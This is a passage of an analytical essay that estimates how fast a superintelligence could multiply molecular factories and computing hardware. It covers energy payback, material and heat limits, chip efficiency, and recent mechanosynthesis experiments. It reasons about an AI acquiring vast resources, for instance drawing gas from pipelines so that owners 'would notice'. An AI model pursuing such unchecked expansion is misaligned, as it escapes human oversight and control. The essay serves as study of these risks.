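| Power sent 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, batteries | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

These are the shortest doubling times that the energy supply allows, and other industries could be slower. The design also depends on some unproven parts. Nobody yet makes this type of perovskite panel on a large scale, and a catalyst in the batteries would have to last a year but has been tested for only hundreds of hours. The factory weights are rough estimates made with the help of an AI model, but the result doesn't depend very strongly on them, because with factories as heavy as today's, the doubling time rises only from 13 days to 32.

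### What molecular manufacturing would change

The main estimate leaves out molecular manufacturing, which the analysis considers at the end. If molecular factories have to store power overnight and send it across a country, they will still need weeks to double, because chemical bonds limit how much energy a battery can hold and wires need enough metal to carry the current. If they do all their work where the sunlight falls, the only energy limit is the thickness of the panels, which would allow a doubling time of several days.

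Fast factories would help most with the factory term, B. The aluminium smelter in the analysis has to run for 16 days before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it. A nanofactory that makes its own mass in an hour reaches that point in about an hour. Without the energy needed to build conventional factories, and without the delays, the system that uses its power on the spot would double in about 1.2 days instead of 9.2. But this assumes that the nanofactory needs no more energy per kilogram than today's industry. Phoenix's design would use more than ten times as much energy per kilogram as making the solar film takes now, so it could build the film quickly, but the film would take longer to generate the energy used to make it.

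The claim about storage may be too pessimistic. The analysis includes an exception for storage material that is almost free, and uses iron ore for that reason. Plants also store energy in almost free material when they make starch from air and water by day and burn it at night. A molecular factory could do something similar with carbon. It would lose some energy in each conversion, but it would not need to build heavy batteries.

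A more ambitious reply is that the machines could grow like plants or algae and need no power grid. Some algae double in a few hours. According to the analysis, algae can't generate electricity, form large stable structures or send energy over long distances, so nothing like them could run an economy. But the machines might not need to do any of this until they had finished growing. They could copy themselves to spread in a thin layer and build computers only at the end.

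A layer of diamond machinery one micrometre thick weighs 3.5 grams per square metre. If it took 133 MJ per kilogram to build and collected 40 watts per square metre, the payback formula gives a little over three hours for it to collect as much energy as it took to build. Freitas estimated that airborne machines one micrometre wide could copy themselves from air and sunlight in about 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours. For machines a tenth as wide, he calculated 1,000 seconds. That seems too fast, because even good absorbers need to be a few tenths of a micrometre thick to catch most of the light.

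Thicker solar-powered machines take longer to copy themselves. Freitas's essay on the economics of nanofactories describes a cube about 14 micrometres wide that would use sunlight to copy itself once a day until the copies covered the Moon. By his own figures for the cube's mass and energy use, each copy needs about ten times the energy he allows for, so it would take about ten days to make.

A layer one micrometre thick over 10,000 square kilometres, an area nearly as large as Jamaica, would weigh only 35,000 tonnes. At the same efficiency, it could produce about 260,000 tonnes of material a day, or a million tonnes in four days. The energy supply therefore does not rule out the fastest scenarios, but they require a machine that fits a solar cell, a chemical plant and a complete factory into a layer that thin, and nobody has designed one.

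### Gas and nuclear power

A superintelligence that wanted to grow quickly might use natural gas instead of sunlight, because gas contains both carbon and energy. The world produces roughly eight million tonnes of gas a day, so a million tonnes of factories would contain about as much carbon as four hours of production. If the factories' chemistry were as efficient as in Drexler's hydrocarbon example, they would need hardly any electricity.

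The 2026 analysis rejects fossil fuels because they are finite and release carbon dioxide. Neither objection matters much for the first million tonnes of products, especially since most of the carbon would end up in them. Getting enough natural gas to one place is harder. The pipeline to a one-gigawatt power station carries about 3,000 tonnes a day, enough to make a million tonnes of carbon products in a little over a year. A hundred such pipelines could supply the same amount in less than a week, but the companies and governments that own them would notice the missing gas.

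Nuclear reactors need little land and run at night. The analysis finds that, at the physical limit, a fission reactor could generate the energy used to build it in days to weeks, much like solar power. It favors solar because reactors are large single projects that take a long time to build, and it expects fusion, which is also speculative, to be worse in this respect. This objection is weaker if molecular factories exist, since they are supposed to build large, complicated things quickly. But a reactor also needs metals and fuel that the air doesn't contain, and it produces no power until it is complete, whereas solar film starts producing power once the first strip is laid.

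### Scarce elements, mining and transport

Carbon is plentiful. The air now contains about 900 billion tonnes of it, so a million tonnes of machines would need about a millionth of that. Freitas estimates that the oceans hold another 38 trillion tonnes as dissolved carbon dioxide, and that coal deposits hold 10 to 20 trillion.

The other elements could be harder to get. The detailed designs for diamond-like machine parts use eight elements, including sulphur, phosphorus and fluorine. Freitas compared the amounts they need with the amounts in living things and in rock, and found the largest shortfall in sulphur. It makes up as much as 8 percent of the designs but only 0.2 percent of the human body and even less of the Earth's crust. A machine that had to collect its own sulphur could take 41 times as long to copy itself.

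For machines that get their materials from air, the shortage is much worse. One of the designs is 91 percent carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which the air supplies, but it is also nearly 4 percent sulphur. To collect enough sulphur for one kilogram of product, the machine would have to filter about 60 million cubic metres of air. Freitas thought a machine made almost entirely of the four common elements was possible in theory, but very difficult.

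An industrial system could buy the sulphur, which refineries produce in large amounts when they clean oil and gas. Some designs also need very little of their rarest ingredients. The Merkle-Freitas assembler needs 30 atoms each of silicon and tin for its tool tips, so a million tonnes of these assemblers would contain about 1.5 tonnes of tin. The difficulty Freitas found therefore mainly affects small machines that have to find all their materials themselves.

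Solar power needs more metal. Scaling the system in the 2026 analysis to about 100 terawatts, roughly five times the world's present energy use, would exhaust the known reserves of iodine and caesium. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and a different panel design might not need caesium. Tin would run short at around 1,000 terawatts. Copper would last until panels covered a large part of the Earth's land.

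Solid ores are slower to use than air or water. Molecular machines could pick dissolved atoms out of a liquid one at a time, but metal in rock is bound in crystals that have to be crushed, melted or dissolved first. Producing a tonne of copper means processing about 200 tonnes of rock. A nanofactory that built everything from carbon would avoid mining, which may be the best reason to expect it to grow faster than ordinary industry.

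Moving materials takes little energy. Carrying a kilogram 1,000 kilometres by rail takes about 0.3 MJ, compared with about 40 MJ to make a kilogram of solar film. But shipping also takes time, and delays matter more when growth is fast. If the factories double every day and a shipment takes five days, the stock of factories is 32 times larger when the shipment arrives than when it left. Suppliers would have to send 32 times what the factories needed on the day of the order. With weekly doubling, the stock would grow by only 64 percent in those five days.

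### How much heat the Earth could take

Even if matter and energy were both plentiful, waste heat would eventually limit the growth. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and it must get warmer to radiate more. In *Nanomedicine*, Freitas puts the sunlight reaching the Earth at 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts and human energy use in 1998 at 1.2 × 10¹³ watts, about 15,000 times less.

His 2000 paper calculates how much heat self-copying machines could add. It uses the physical law that a warm surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature:

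heat from machines = c × temperature⁴ − sunlight

The temperature is in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), and c is about 2.8 × 10⁷ for a planet of the Earth's size. Without machines, this simple model gives an average temperature of 281 kelvins, or about 8 °C. A four-degree rise would allow about 10¹⁶ watts of extra heat, which is roughly 6 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth and 500 times present human energy use.

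The table shows how large a stock of machines could become before reaching that limit, if copying produces 100 MJ of heat per kilogram.

| Time per copy | Largest stock below the limit | Doublings from one microgram |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 10 million tonnes | 63 |
| 1 hour | 360 million tonnes | 68 |
| 1 day | 9 billion tonnes | 73 |
| 1 week | 60 billion tonnes | 76 |

All of these are well above a million tonnes, which takes only 60 doublings to reach. Beyond the limit, the stock would stop doubling and grow at a constant rate of about 100,000 tonnes per second. The limit mattered to Freitas because he was studying machines that consume the whole biosphere, some five trillion tonnes. At four degrees of warming, their last doubling alone would take about 20 months, which would give people time to notice and respond.

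Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, had several concerns about the paper but welcomed its hard numbers, which the debate had too often lacked. McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, objected to the assumption that the heat must force the machines to work at higher temperatures and so limit their spread.

The limit is less strict over short periods, because the formula gives the temperature that the Earth would eventually reach, and air and water take time to warm up. By Freitas's figure for the heat capacity of the atmosphere, 10¹⁶ watts would warm the air by less than 0.2 degrees a day, even if none of the heat escaped. Machines that needed only a week could go well past the limit before the average temperature rose by four degrees, although the places where they worked would get much hotter.

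The source of the energy also matters. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) points out that solar power redirects heat that was arriving anyway, while fossil and nuclear fuels add new heat. Solar panels can still add some heat, because they are dark and absorb sunlight that pale desert sand would have reflected. Even so, factories that run on sunlight would probably run out of land before they reached Freitas's limit. Panels on all of the Earth's land would deliver about 6,000 terawatts and weigh 15 billion tonnes, which is 14 doublings beyond a million tonnes.

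Finished machines keep producing heat after the copying stops. Freitas later estimated that the Earth could tolerate about ten kilograms of active molecular machinery per person without ecological damage. For today's population, that is roughly 80 million tonnes, which is only about six doublings from one million tonnes.

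## How much computing would the copied factories yield?

A million tonnes of nanofactories would give an AI little computing power, because the computers inside them would be controlling the fabricators. To provide more, the factories must at some point switch from copying themselves to making computers.

If a kilogram of computer takes as long to make as a kilogram of factory, the factories need only one more replication time to make their own mass in computers. If it takes ten times as long, factories that copy themselves in a day need ten more days at the end. Forethought's model of fast copying is the fruit fly, which can grow a brain in a week. But that brain can't run arbitrary software, so the example doesn't settle which case is more likely. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, accept that flexible chips might take longer to make than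 brains.

### What a working computer contains

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, one of the leading AI computers, fills a rack and has 72 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of an AI's arithmetic. It has 1,296 chips in all, including memory. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* also lists nine trays of switches that connect the GPUs, cable cartridges, four 110-kilowatt power shelves, and a bus bar that carries 5,000 amperes. Liquid cools the computing trays, and the heat then has to leave the building. Epoch AI estimates that for every watt an AI chip uses, servers, networking, cooling and other infrastructure use another 1.5 watts.

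Even a nanofactory with full closure might not be able to make some of these. Missing memory would be as serious as missing processors, because an AI model's parameters have to be stored. Even for ordinary chips, arithmetic speed is an incomplete measure of how much AI they can run. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw 8-bit computing grew only 2.6-fold.

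| | One Rubin GPU | Rack of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (4-bit operations per second, training) | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Memory | 288 gigabytes | 20.7 terabytes |
| Power, including a share of the site | 2.5 kW | 180 kW |
| Mass, including a share of the rack (assumed) | 28 kg | 2 tonnes |

The power figures come from NVIDIA's specification for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 GPUs. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack, presumably to cover peaks. The specifications give no mass, so two tonnes is a rough assumption. If that is about right, a current rack draws around 0.1 kilowatts per kilogram. That number is rising. The previous generation's rack also had 72 GPUs but drew about 120 kilowatts, according to its user guide (NVIDIA 2025).

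### A million tonnes of computers

Three numbers determine how much computing a given mass of hardware provides:

operations per second = mass × power per kilogram × operations per joule

If the new hardware draws 1 kilowatt per kilogram while running, about ten times as much as a current rack, a million tonnes of it would draw 1 terawatt (TW). The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which is an average of 55 gigawatts. The new computers would draw about 18 times as much, or more than a quarter of the world's electricity. Their heat would be a ten-thousandth of the amount that would eventually warm the Earth by four degrees.

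At the efficiency of NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site (1.4 × 10¹³ operations per joule), 1 TW gives 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations per second, as much as 400 million Rubin GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, so a terawatt of equally efficient hardware would have 33 times their computing power. But ordinary industry is already growing quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold per year. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it would increase 33-fold in less than four years.

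The power supply would weigh more than the computers. Thin solar panels would weigh 2,500 tonnes per gigawatt, so 1 TW would need 2.5 million tonnes of them, covering 25,000 square kilometres, about the area of Sicily. If the factories produced a million tonnes of equipment in total, fewer than 300,000 tonnes of it could be computers.

Now suppose that the energy per operation falls a thousandfold. The AI could take the gain as lower power use, less hardware or more computing:

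| Efficiency | Mass of computers | Power | Solar panels | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1 million tonnes | 1 TW | 2.5 million tonnes | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 times better, at 1 watt per kilogram | 1 million tonnes | 1 GW | 2,500 tonnes | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 times better, at 1 kilowatt per kilogram | 1,000 tonnes | 1 GW | 2,500 tonnes | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 times better, at 1 kilowatt per kilogram | 1 million tonnes | 1 TW | 2.5 million tonnes | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |

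A thousandfold improvement in efficiency would increase computing about as much as ten doublings of the stock, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, but without the thousandfold increase in matter and energy that the doublings would need. If solar power limits the factories to one doubling every 11 days, as it would with Phoenix's energy use, ten doublings take nearly four months. A superintelligence might therefore gain more from better computers than from faster factories.

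### Better chips or a new kind of computer

The factories could make improved versions of today's electronic chips, which would run the AI's existing software with few changes. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how efficient such chips could become if they used CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current processors. They combined two estimates, one based on the energy lost in a chip's wiring and one that adds up the main uses of energy in a chip designed purely for efficiency. The result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. They aimed only to get the order of magnitude right, so a thousandfold gain isn't completely ruled out, but it would probably need a different technology.

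Electronic chips also need materials that a diamond-building factory doesn't handle, including silicon, metal for wiring, insulators, and dopants such as boron and phosphorus. Each extra material would need its own feedstock, tools and reactions. The factory could buy small amounts of rare ingredients, but a rack also contains a lot of copper. Carbon nanotubes also conduct electricity and might replace some of the copper, but the equipment would need redesigning.

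The alternative is a molecular computer made mostly of carbon, which would suit the factory better but would need new processors, memory and software. The best-known design is Drexler's rod logic, in which sliding rods do the work of transistors. Freitas puts its performance at about 10¹⁶ instructions per joule. That is about 700 times the figure for the Rubin site, though the Rubin figure counts 4-bit operations rather than instructions.

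Rod logic would also be so compact that heat would be a problem. At full speed it would give off about 10¹² watts per cubic metre, so one cubic metre would draw as much power as the million tonnes of computers in the example. A Vera Rubin rack gives off about 140 kilowatts per cubic metre. Even the cooling that Drexler thought possible, 100 kilowatts per cubic centimetre, would remove only a tenth of rod logic's heat. Engineers would have to run the rods more slowly or spread them out among pipes and power lines. Nearly all the mass the factories produced would therefore be power supply and cooling rather than processors.

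Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle use far less energy. Merkle, Freitas and colleagues (2018) calculate in *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* that a molecular joint in such a machine would lose about 2.4 × 10⁻²⁷ joules per movement at 100 million cycles per second. But the machine would benefit fully only if all its logic were reversible, and it would still need devices to exchange signals with ordinary electronics. Nobody has built either kind of molecular computer.

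### How far hardware could go

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate how much further AI can progress. They measure progress in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware, so halving the computing a program needs for the same result doubles effective compute. They call their work a rough research note.

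They rely on Ho and colleagues' estimate that present types of chip can still improve by a factor of roughly 100 to 200. They then consider what a different technology could achieve. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, which allows at most 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. If each operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, the maximum is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. That is three million times today's figure of about 10¹³, an improvement they round down to six powers of ten. Reversible computing could exceed this maximum.

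The estimate for chip production starts from energy. When it was made, AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, and it assumes this share could rise about a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would power 300,000 times as much hardware of the same efficiency, or about five powers of ten more. The 1 TW example would take up about one and a half of those five. Capturing all of the sun's output from space would add another nine. AI's share of electricity has grown since the estimate was made, so part of the hundredfold increase has already happened.

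In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and colleagues describe three separate feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress:

| Feedback loop | What AI improves | Longest delay at present | Chance that the loop accelerates on its own | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² to 10¹³ |
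| Chip technology | The quality of each chip | Many months to fit new technology into plants and make enough chips | 65% | 10⁶ |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Years to build new plants | 80% | 10⁵ on Earth |

A loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. In the production loop, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in the robots themselves makes the loop accelerate. The percentages leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

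Molecular manufacturing would mainly shorten the delays in the two hardware loops. Production would not be held up for years while a new chip plant was built, and a nanofactory might switch to a better computer design as soon as it was ready, provided the factory could already handle the materials. But molecular manufacturing would not raise the energy limit on production. The software loop has the most room to grow and the shortest delay, and Davidson and colleagues expect it to start first.

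### More copies

The simplest use of extra hardware is to run more copies of the AI. If each copy needs the same computing as before, 33 times the computing can run 33 times as many copies.

A very loose comparison with the human brain gives a sense of these numbers. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman treats one H100, an older NVIDIA chip, as roughly equal to a brain in computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world had more than 15 million H100s' worth of AI chips by January 2026. On that basis, 33 times as much computing power would equal around 500 million brains. A brain runs on only 20 watts, so computers that matched its efficiency could run 50 billion brain equivalents on the same terawatt, a hundred times as many.

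Shulman argues that large numbers of copies would be valuable even if none were smarter than the best human professionals. When a country's population doubles, its economy usually at least doubles once it has built the extra housing and equipment, and he expects AI workers to have a similar effect. So far, however, the computer industry's revenue has doubled only about once for every five doublings in the amount of computing, which is roughly a 33-fold increase. Shulman attributes this to the small share of jobs that computers could do. As AI replaces human labour across the economy, he expects each doubling of computing to at least double revenue.

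### Faster copies

Making each copy think faster is harder, because many of the steps must happen in order. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and for each one it must read its parameters from memory. A Rubin GPU takes 15 milliseconds to read all 288 gigabytes of its memory. A model that filled the memory and had to read all of it for every token could therefore produce at most about 67 tokens per second in any one conversation, however fast the processor was.

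Splitting the model among many GPUs shortens the reading time, but the GPUs then have to exchange results. Each layer of the model also needs the output of the one before. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) identifies this dependence as one of the main barriers to using more hardware at once. Past a certain point, extra GPUs sit idle until results arrive from the others.

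Distance makes the waiting worse. If the computers in the example sat among their solar panels, they would be spread over an area about 160 kilometres wide. Light takes roughly 0.8 milliseconds to cross that distance in an optical fibre. A model with 100 layers that sent its data across the area after every layer would take 80 milliseconds per token just to move the data, more than five times as long as the single GPU takes to read its memory. Each copy of the model would therefore have to run in one place, though separate copies could still exchange finished work over long distances without much trouble.

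Compact molecular computers would reduce these delays, but their heat limits how tightly engineers can pack them. Signals inside purely mechanical ones would also be slow, because a push travels through a diamond rod at the speed of sound in diamond, around 17,000 times slower than light.

### Larger training runs

Extra hardware could also train a larger model. Training repeats a cycle in which the computers process a batch of examples, work out how the parameters should change, and update them before starting the next batch. Larger batches let more chips work at once, but beyond a certain size they hardly reduce the number of cycles needed. Each cycle also has to go through the model's layers in order, so it takes a minimum time no matter how many chips share the work.

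Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that, because of this, chips in a three-month training run on 2024 technology would start to sit idle above about 10²⁸ operations, and a run of more than about 10³¹ would be impossible. They thought better connections between chips could raise these limits by a factor of 100 at most. Going further would require new training methods that work with much larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers.

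Running at full speed for three months, the 1 TW of computers in the example would perform about 10³² operations, ten times as many as the largest possible training run could use. If they were a thousand times more efficient, they would perform about 10³⁵, which exceeds the limit even with the best connections. The AI could let a run last longer, but that would defeat the purpose of multiplying its hardware in weeks. It would more likely use the computers for many separate runs or to run more copies of itself, unless it found better training methods first.

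Training also brings diminishing returns. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a thousandfold increase in effective compute has recently produced one jump in ability like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. At that rate, 33 times the hardware would give about half a jump, and a thousandfold gain in efficiency would add one more. Extra resources help even less with some problems, such as forecasting local weather. Shulman says in the 80,000 Hours interview that weather is so chaotic that an economy a trillion times larger might extend the forecast by only a week or so.

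The value of the new hardware would therefore depend on what was limiting the AI. If it had millions of separate tasks and too few copies to do them, 33 times as many copies could do about 33 times the work. The extra copies would help very little if the AI was waiting for a single long calculation or the result of an experiment.

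## How far have the experiments come?

Physicists have been moving single atoms since 1990, when two IBM researchers pushed xenon atoms across a nickel surface with a scanning tunnelling microscope. This instrument holds a sharp metal tip so close to a surface that a small current flows between them, and changes in the current reveal the atoms below. Xenon barely sticks to nickel, so moving it breaks no chemical bonds. In the mid-1990s, other groups did break bonds, using electrons from the tip to knock chosen hydrogen atoms off silicon. Researchers later used this technique to build a transistor around a single phosphorus atom. In 2003, a Japanese team pulled single silicon atoms out of a surface by mechanical force alone. Building diamond proved harder. Freitas and Merkle spent much of the 2000s calculating which tools could do it, and in 2008 the British physicist Philip Moriarty began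 a project to test such reactions in the laboratory, but the project never got diamond mechanosynthesis to work.

The main recent results come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. Freitas and Merkle helped write its main papers. According to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the company began as Nanofactory Corporation, and Canadian Bank Note, a printer of banknotes and passports, bought it in 2017. Damian Allis, a chemist at the company, had worked on the theory for over 22 years before he could report an experiment, according to Future Timeline. The Canadian government paid for part of the work.

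CBN builds on silicon instead of diamond. Silicon forms strong bonds, conducts well enough for the microscope when doped, and has the surface that chipmakers and physicists know best.

### How the inverted microscope works

In an ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope, nobody knows exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, which is a serious problem if the tip has to take part in a chemical reaction. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, solved this by swapping the roles of tip and sample. Molecules of known structure stand on a flat silicon surface, and the probe above them is a silicon chip with a flat end. As the chip passes over a molecule, the current produces an image of the chip. Each molecule serves as both microscope tip and tool, and the flat end of the chip is the build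 site.

The chip is three millimetres square and carries a pyramid 0.2 millimetres tall. Heating it to 1,200 °C for five minutes leaves a clean terrace tens of nanometres wide at the top of the pyramid, and the same chip can go through this at least a dozen times. The team had previously tried to make clean silicon tips inside the microscope, which took from a few hours to a month per tip.

Each tool molecule has 49 atoms. Its body is a stiff cage of carbon atoms with one germanium atom, and three legs anchor it to the surface. A pair of carbon atoms sits on top of the germanium, with an iodine atom as a protective cap. The molecules land on the surface at random, and the experimenters use the ones that stand upright.

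Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used these tools to add carbon to the chip. They worked in ultra-high vacuum at 4 K, four degrees above absolute zero. Placing one pair of carbon atoms takes six steps:

1. A coat of hydrogen makes the chip unreactive. Voltage pulses remove two hydrogen atoms at the target, which exposes two reactive silicon atoms.
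2. Away from the target, a higher voltage knocks the iodine cap off the tool.
3. The experimenters line up the tool with the target and set the voltage to zero, so that no current flows during the reaction.
4. They bring the chip and the tool together, withdraw, and take an image. If nothing has changed, they repeat this, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time.
5. At a certain depth, the outer carbon atom bonds to one of the reactive silicon atoms. As the chip withdraws, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks. The carbon pair stays on the chip, tips over, and bonds to the other reactive silicon atom.
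6. The experimenters move the chip over a fresh molecule and use it to take an image of the result. The same molecule can then deliver the next pair.

The pressing makes the reaction happen. Barrera and colleagues calculated this for a simpler case, in which the tool takes a hydrogen atom from the chip. If the tool stops 0.1 nanometres too far away, the energy barrier to the reaction is about 1.2 electronvolts, thousands of times the thermal energy at 4 K. Moving the tool closer shrinks the barrier until it disappears. The experimenters can therefore choose where and when the reaction happens just by moving the chip.

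### Adding carbon

In the first experiment, Barrera and colleagues removed exactly one hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 attempts, but it was the atom they had aimed at in only 20 of those. In the failed attempt, the tool broke, the next approach went too deep, and a large area of the chip lost its hydrogen. They removed a second atom near the first in all 24 attempts, and it was the one they had aimed at in 21.

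Cowie and colleagues then measured how often they could add carbon correctly. They built a pattern of eight carbon atoms in four steps and repeated each step many times:

| Step | Successes | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair on an empty site | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place another pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair into a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
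| Extend the other pair in the same way | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Multiplying the four yields gives about a 70 percent chance of completing the whole pattern without an error. The largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. If each of nine steps succeeds 93 percent of the time, all nine would succeed about 52 percent of the time (0.93⁹).

The most common identified failure, seen in nine of the 351 attempts, was that the tool took a hydrogen atom from a neighbouring site instead of delivering its carbon. The last step had a separate problem, producing the same wrong structure more than once. Cowie and colleagues suspect that the new carbon sometimes bonds to the adjacent finished chain. If they are right, yields could fall as structures become denser, because each new fragment would have more neighbours to react with.

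### Removing silicon

Another of the company's 2026 papers, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues), shows how much the outcome depends on the surface and the tool. The team pressed the same kind of tool onto bare silicon, without the coat of hydrogen. The tool delivered its carbon pair in only 107 of 197 attempts (54 percent), and the pair could settle in any of three positions. In many of the other attempts, the tool kept its carbon and pulled a silicon atom out of the chip. The team could rarely carry out more than about five planned steps in a row.

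When the chip withdraws, it stretches a short chain of bonds, and the outcome depends on which breaks first. One bond joins the carbon pair to the tool's germanium atom, and another joins it to the silicon atom on the chip. Their calculated strengths are 5.21 and 5.18 electronvolts, so close that the calculation can't reliably predict which will break. The silicon atom is also attached to the chip by three weaker bonds, which can break one after another. On the hydrogen-coated chip, only one of the 351 attempts seems to have pulled out a silicon atom.

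Blue and colleagues then designed a tool for removing silicon. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair with a bond of 5.49 electronvolts, about five percent stronger. They also shortened the legs so that the molecule could attach to the surface in fewer ways. The new tool never delivered its carbon pair. It removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The team used it to cut an L-shaped pattern by removing about ten silicon atoms in sequence. They also corrected a simple error, using another tool to pick up a second silicon atom that one attempt had knocked loose and left on the surface.

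Smalley objected that pushing molecules together would mostly produce the wrong reaction unless something like an enzyme guided them in a liquid. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* argues that the CBN papers begin to answer this objection experimentally. Smalley was wrong about these reactions, which work in a vacuum without an enzyme and usually give the intended product. But the results on bare silicon show that he was right to worry about side reactions. The chemists had to prepare the surface or redesign the tool to suppress them, and they may have to do so again for each new type of reaction.

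The evidence for what the tools built is indirect, because the experimenters identify each structure by comparing its image with a simulation. A different method gives these identifications some support. MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026), in *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, let acetylene settle on silicon and used electrons to strip off its hydrogen, which left carbon pairs with the same three appearances. This works on a single molecule or on an area more than ten nanometres in radius, but the acetylene lands at random, so the experimenters can't choose where the carbon goes. MacLean and colleagues also work at CBN, and Blue and colleagues treat their data as company property and consider academic requests for it case by case, so an independent test would probably require another laboratory to repeat the work.

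### The "nanofabricator" of August 2026

In August 2026, the Danish company Atlant 3D launched a machine called the Nanofabricator Pro. According to Dexter (2026), in *Будущее уже наступило?* ("Has the future already arrived?"), it uses a process called Direct Atomic Layer Processing to make samples of new materials for chips, chip packaging and quantum devices. This is more modest than the article's headline, which describes a device with which AI can assemble matter one atom at a time. Dexter cites another news site, not a scientific paper.

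Atomic layer methods control how thick a film grows, to within about one layer of atoms, but not the position of each atom or the bonds it forms. The Nanofabricator Pro is therefore not a nanofactory in Drexler's sense, and there is no sign that it can copy itself.

ATLANT 3D's machine could still speed up research. The company's launch statement (ATLANT 3D, 2026) presents it as a platform for discovering materials with AI. Dexter reports that the company plans to add measuring instruments so that an AI could propose a material, have the machine make it, and use the measurements to choose the next one.

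### How far this is from a nanofactory

The yields are high for a new kind of chemistry but far too low for molecular manufacturing. A cube of diamond one nanometre wide contains about 176 carbon atoms, which would take 88 deliveries of two atoms each. If each delivery succeeded 93 percent of the time, only about one cube in 600 would be free of errors. The tool that had no failures in 163 attempts could still have a true failure rate as high as one in 55, while Drexler's minimal assembler needs an error rate of about one per hundred million operations.

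But yields can improve quickly. The share of successful deliveries rose from 54 to 93 percent when chemists coated the chip with hydrogen and chose the target sites in advance. Chemists can also change the tool's central atom, its legs and the fragment it carries. So far they have moved the chip only straight up and down during the reaction, and moving it sideways might help break the right bond.

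None of the CBN papers gives a speed in atoms per hour, but the procedure allows a rough estimate. In the hydrogen experiment that Barrera and colleagues describe in detail, the tool needed four approaches, with an image after each. Placing a carbon pair also requires images of the site before the work starts, after the hydrogen is removed, after the tool is uncapped, and at the end with a fresh molecule. That makes about eight images for two atoms. If an image takes one minute, the microscope places about 15 atoms per hour. At that rate, building Hall's simple robot arm, which has ten million atoms, would take 76 years. Drexler's assembler was supposed to work 240 million times as fast as the microscope.

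Most of that time goes into taking images. The experimenters can't skip them yet, partly because the microscope drifts and they use the images to correct its position. If they could skip them and place a pair every second, the ten million atoms would take 58 days. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. Such a system could work day and night, but it would still have to wait for the microscope to scan.

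Keeping a factory at 4 K would take a lot of power. Even a perfect refrigerator needs about 74 watts to remove one watt of heat at that temperature. Phoenix's 200-kilowatt factory would need at least 15 megawatts for cooling at 4 K, compared with about 0.6 megawatts at 77 K. The 100 successes at 77 K are therefore among the more encouraging results. Thermal vibration is about four times larger at 77 K than at 4 K, but only doubles between 77 K and room temperature. However, only the removal of silicon has worked at 77 K, and all the carbon deliveries were at 4 K. Loose atoms can also wander across a warmer surface.

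The structures are also very simple. The tallest is a chain of four carbon atoms attached to the silicon, whereas in diamond each carbon atom bonds to four others in a rigid three-dimensional network. Building that network would require other reactions and perhaps other fragments. An earlier CBN tool carries a single carbon atom with two hydrogens, according to Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), but the 2026 papers report adding only carbon pairs.

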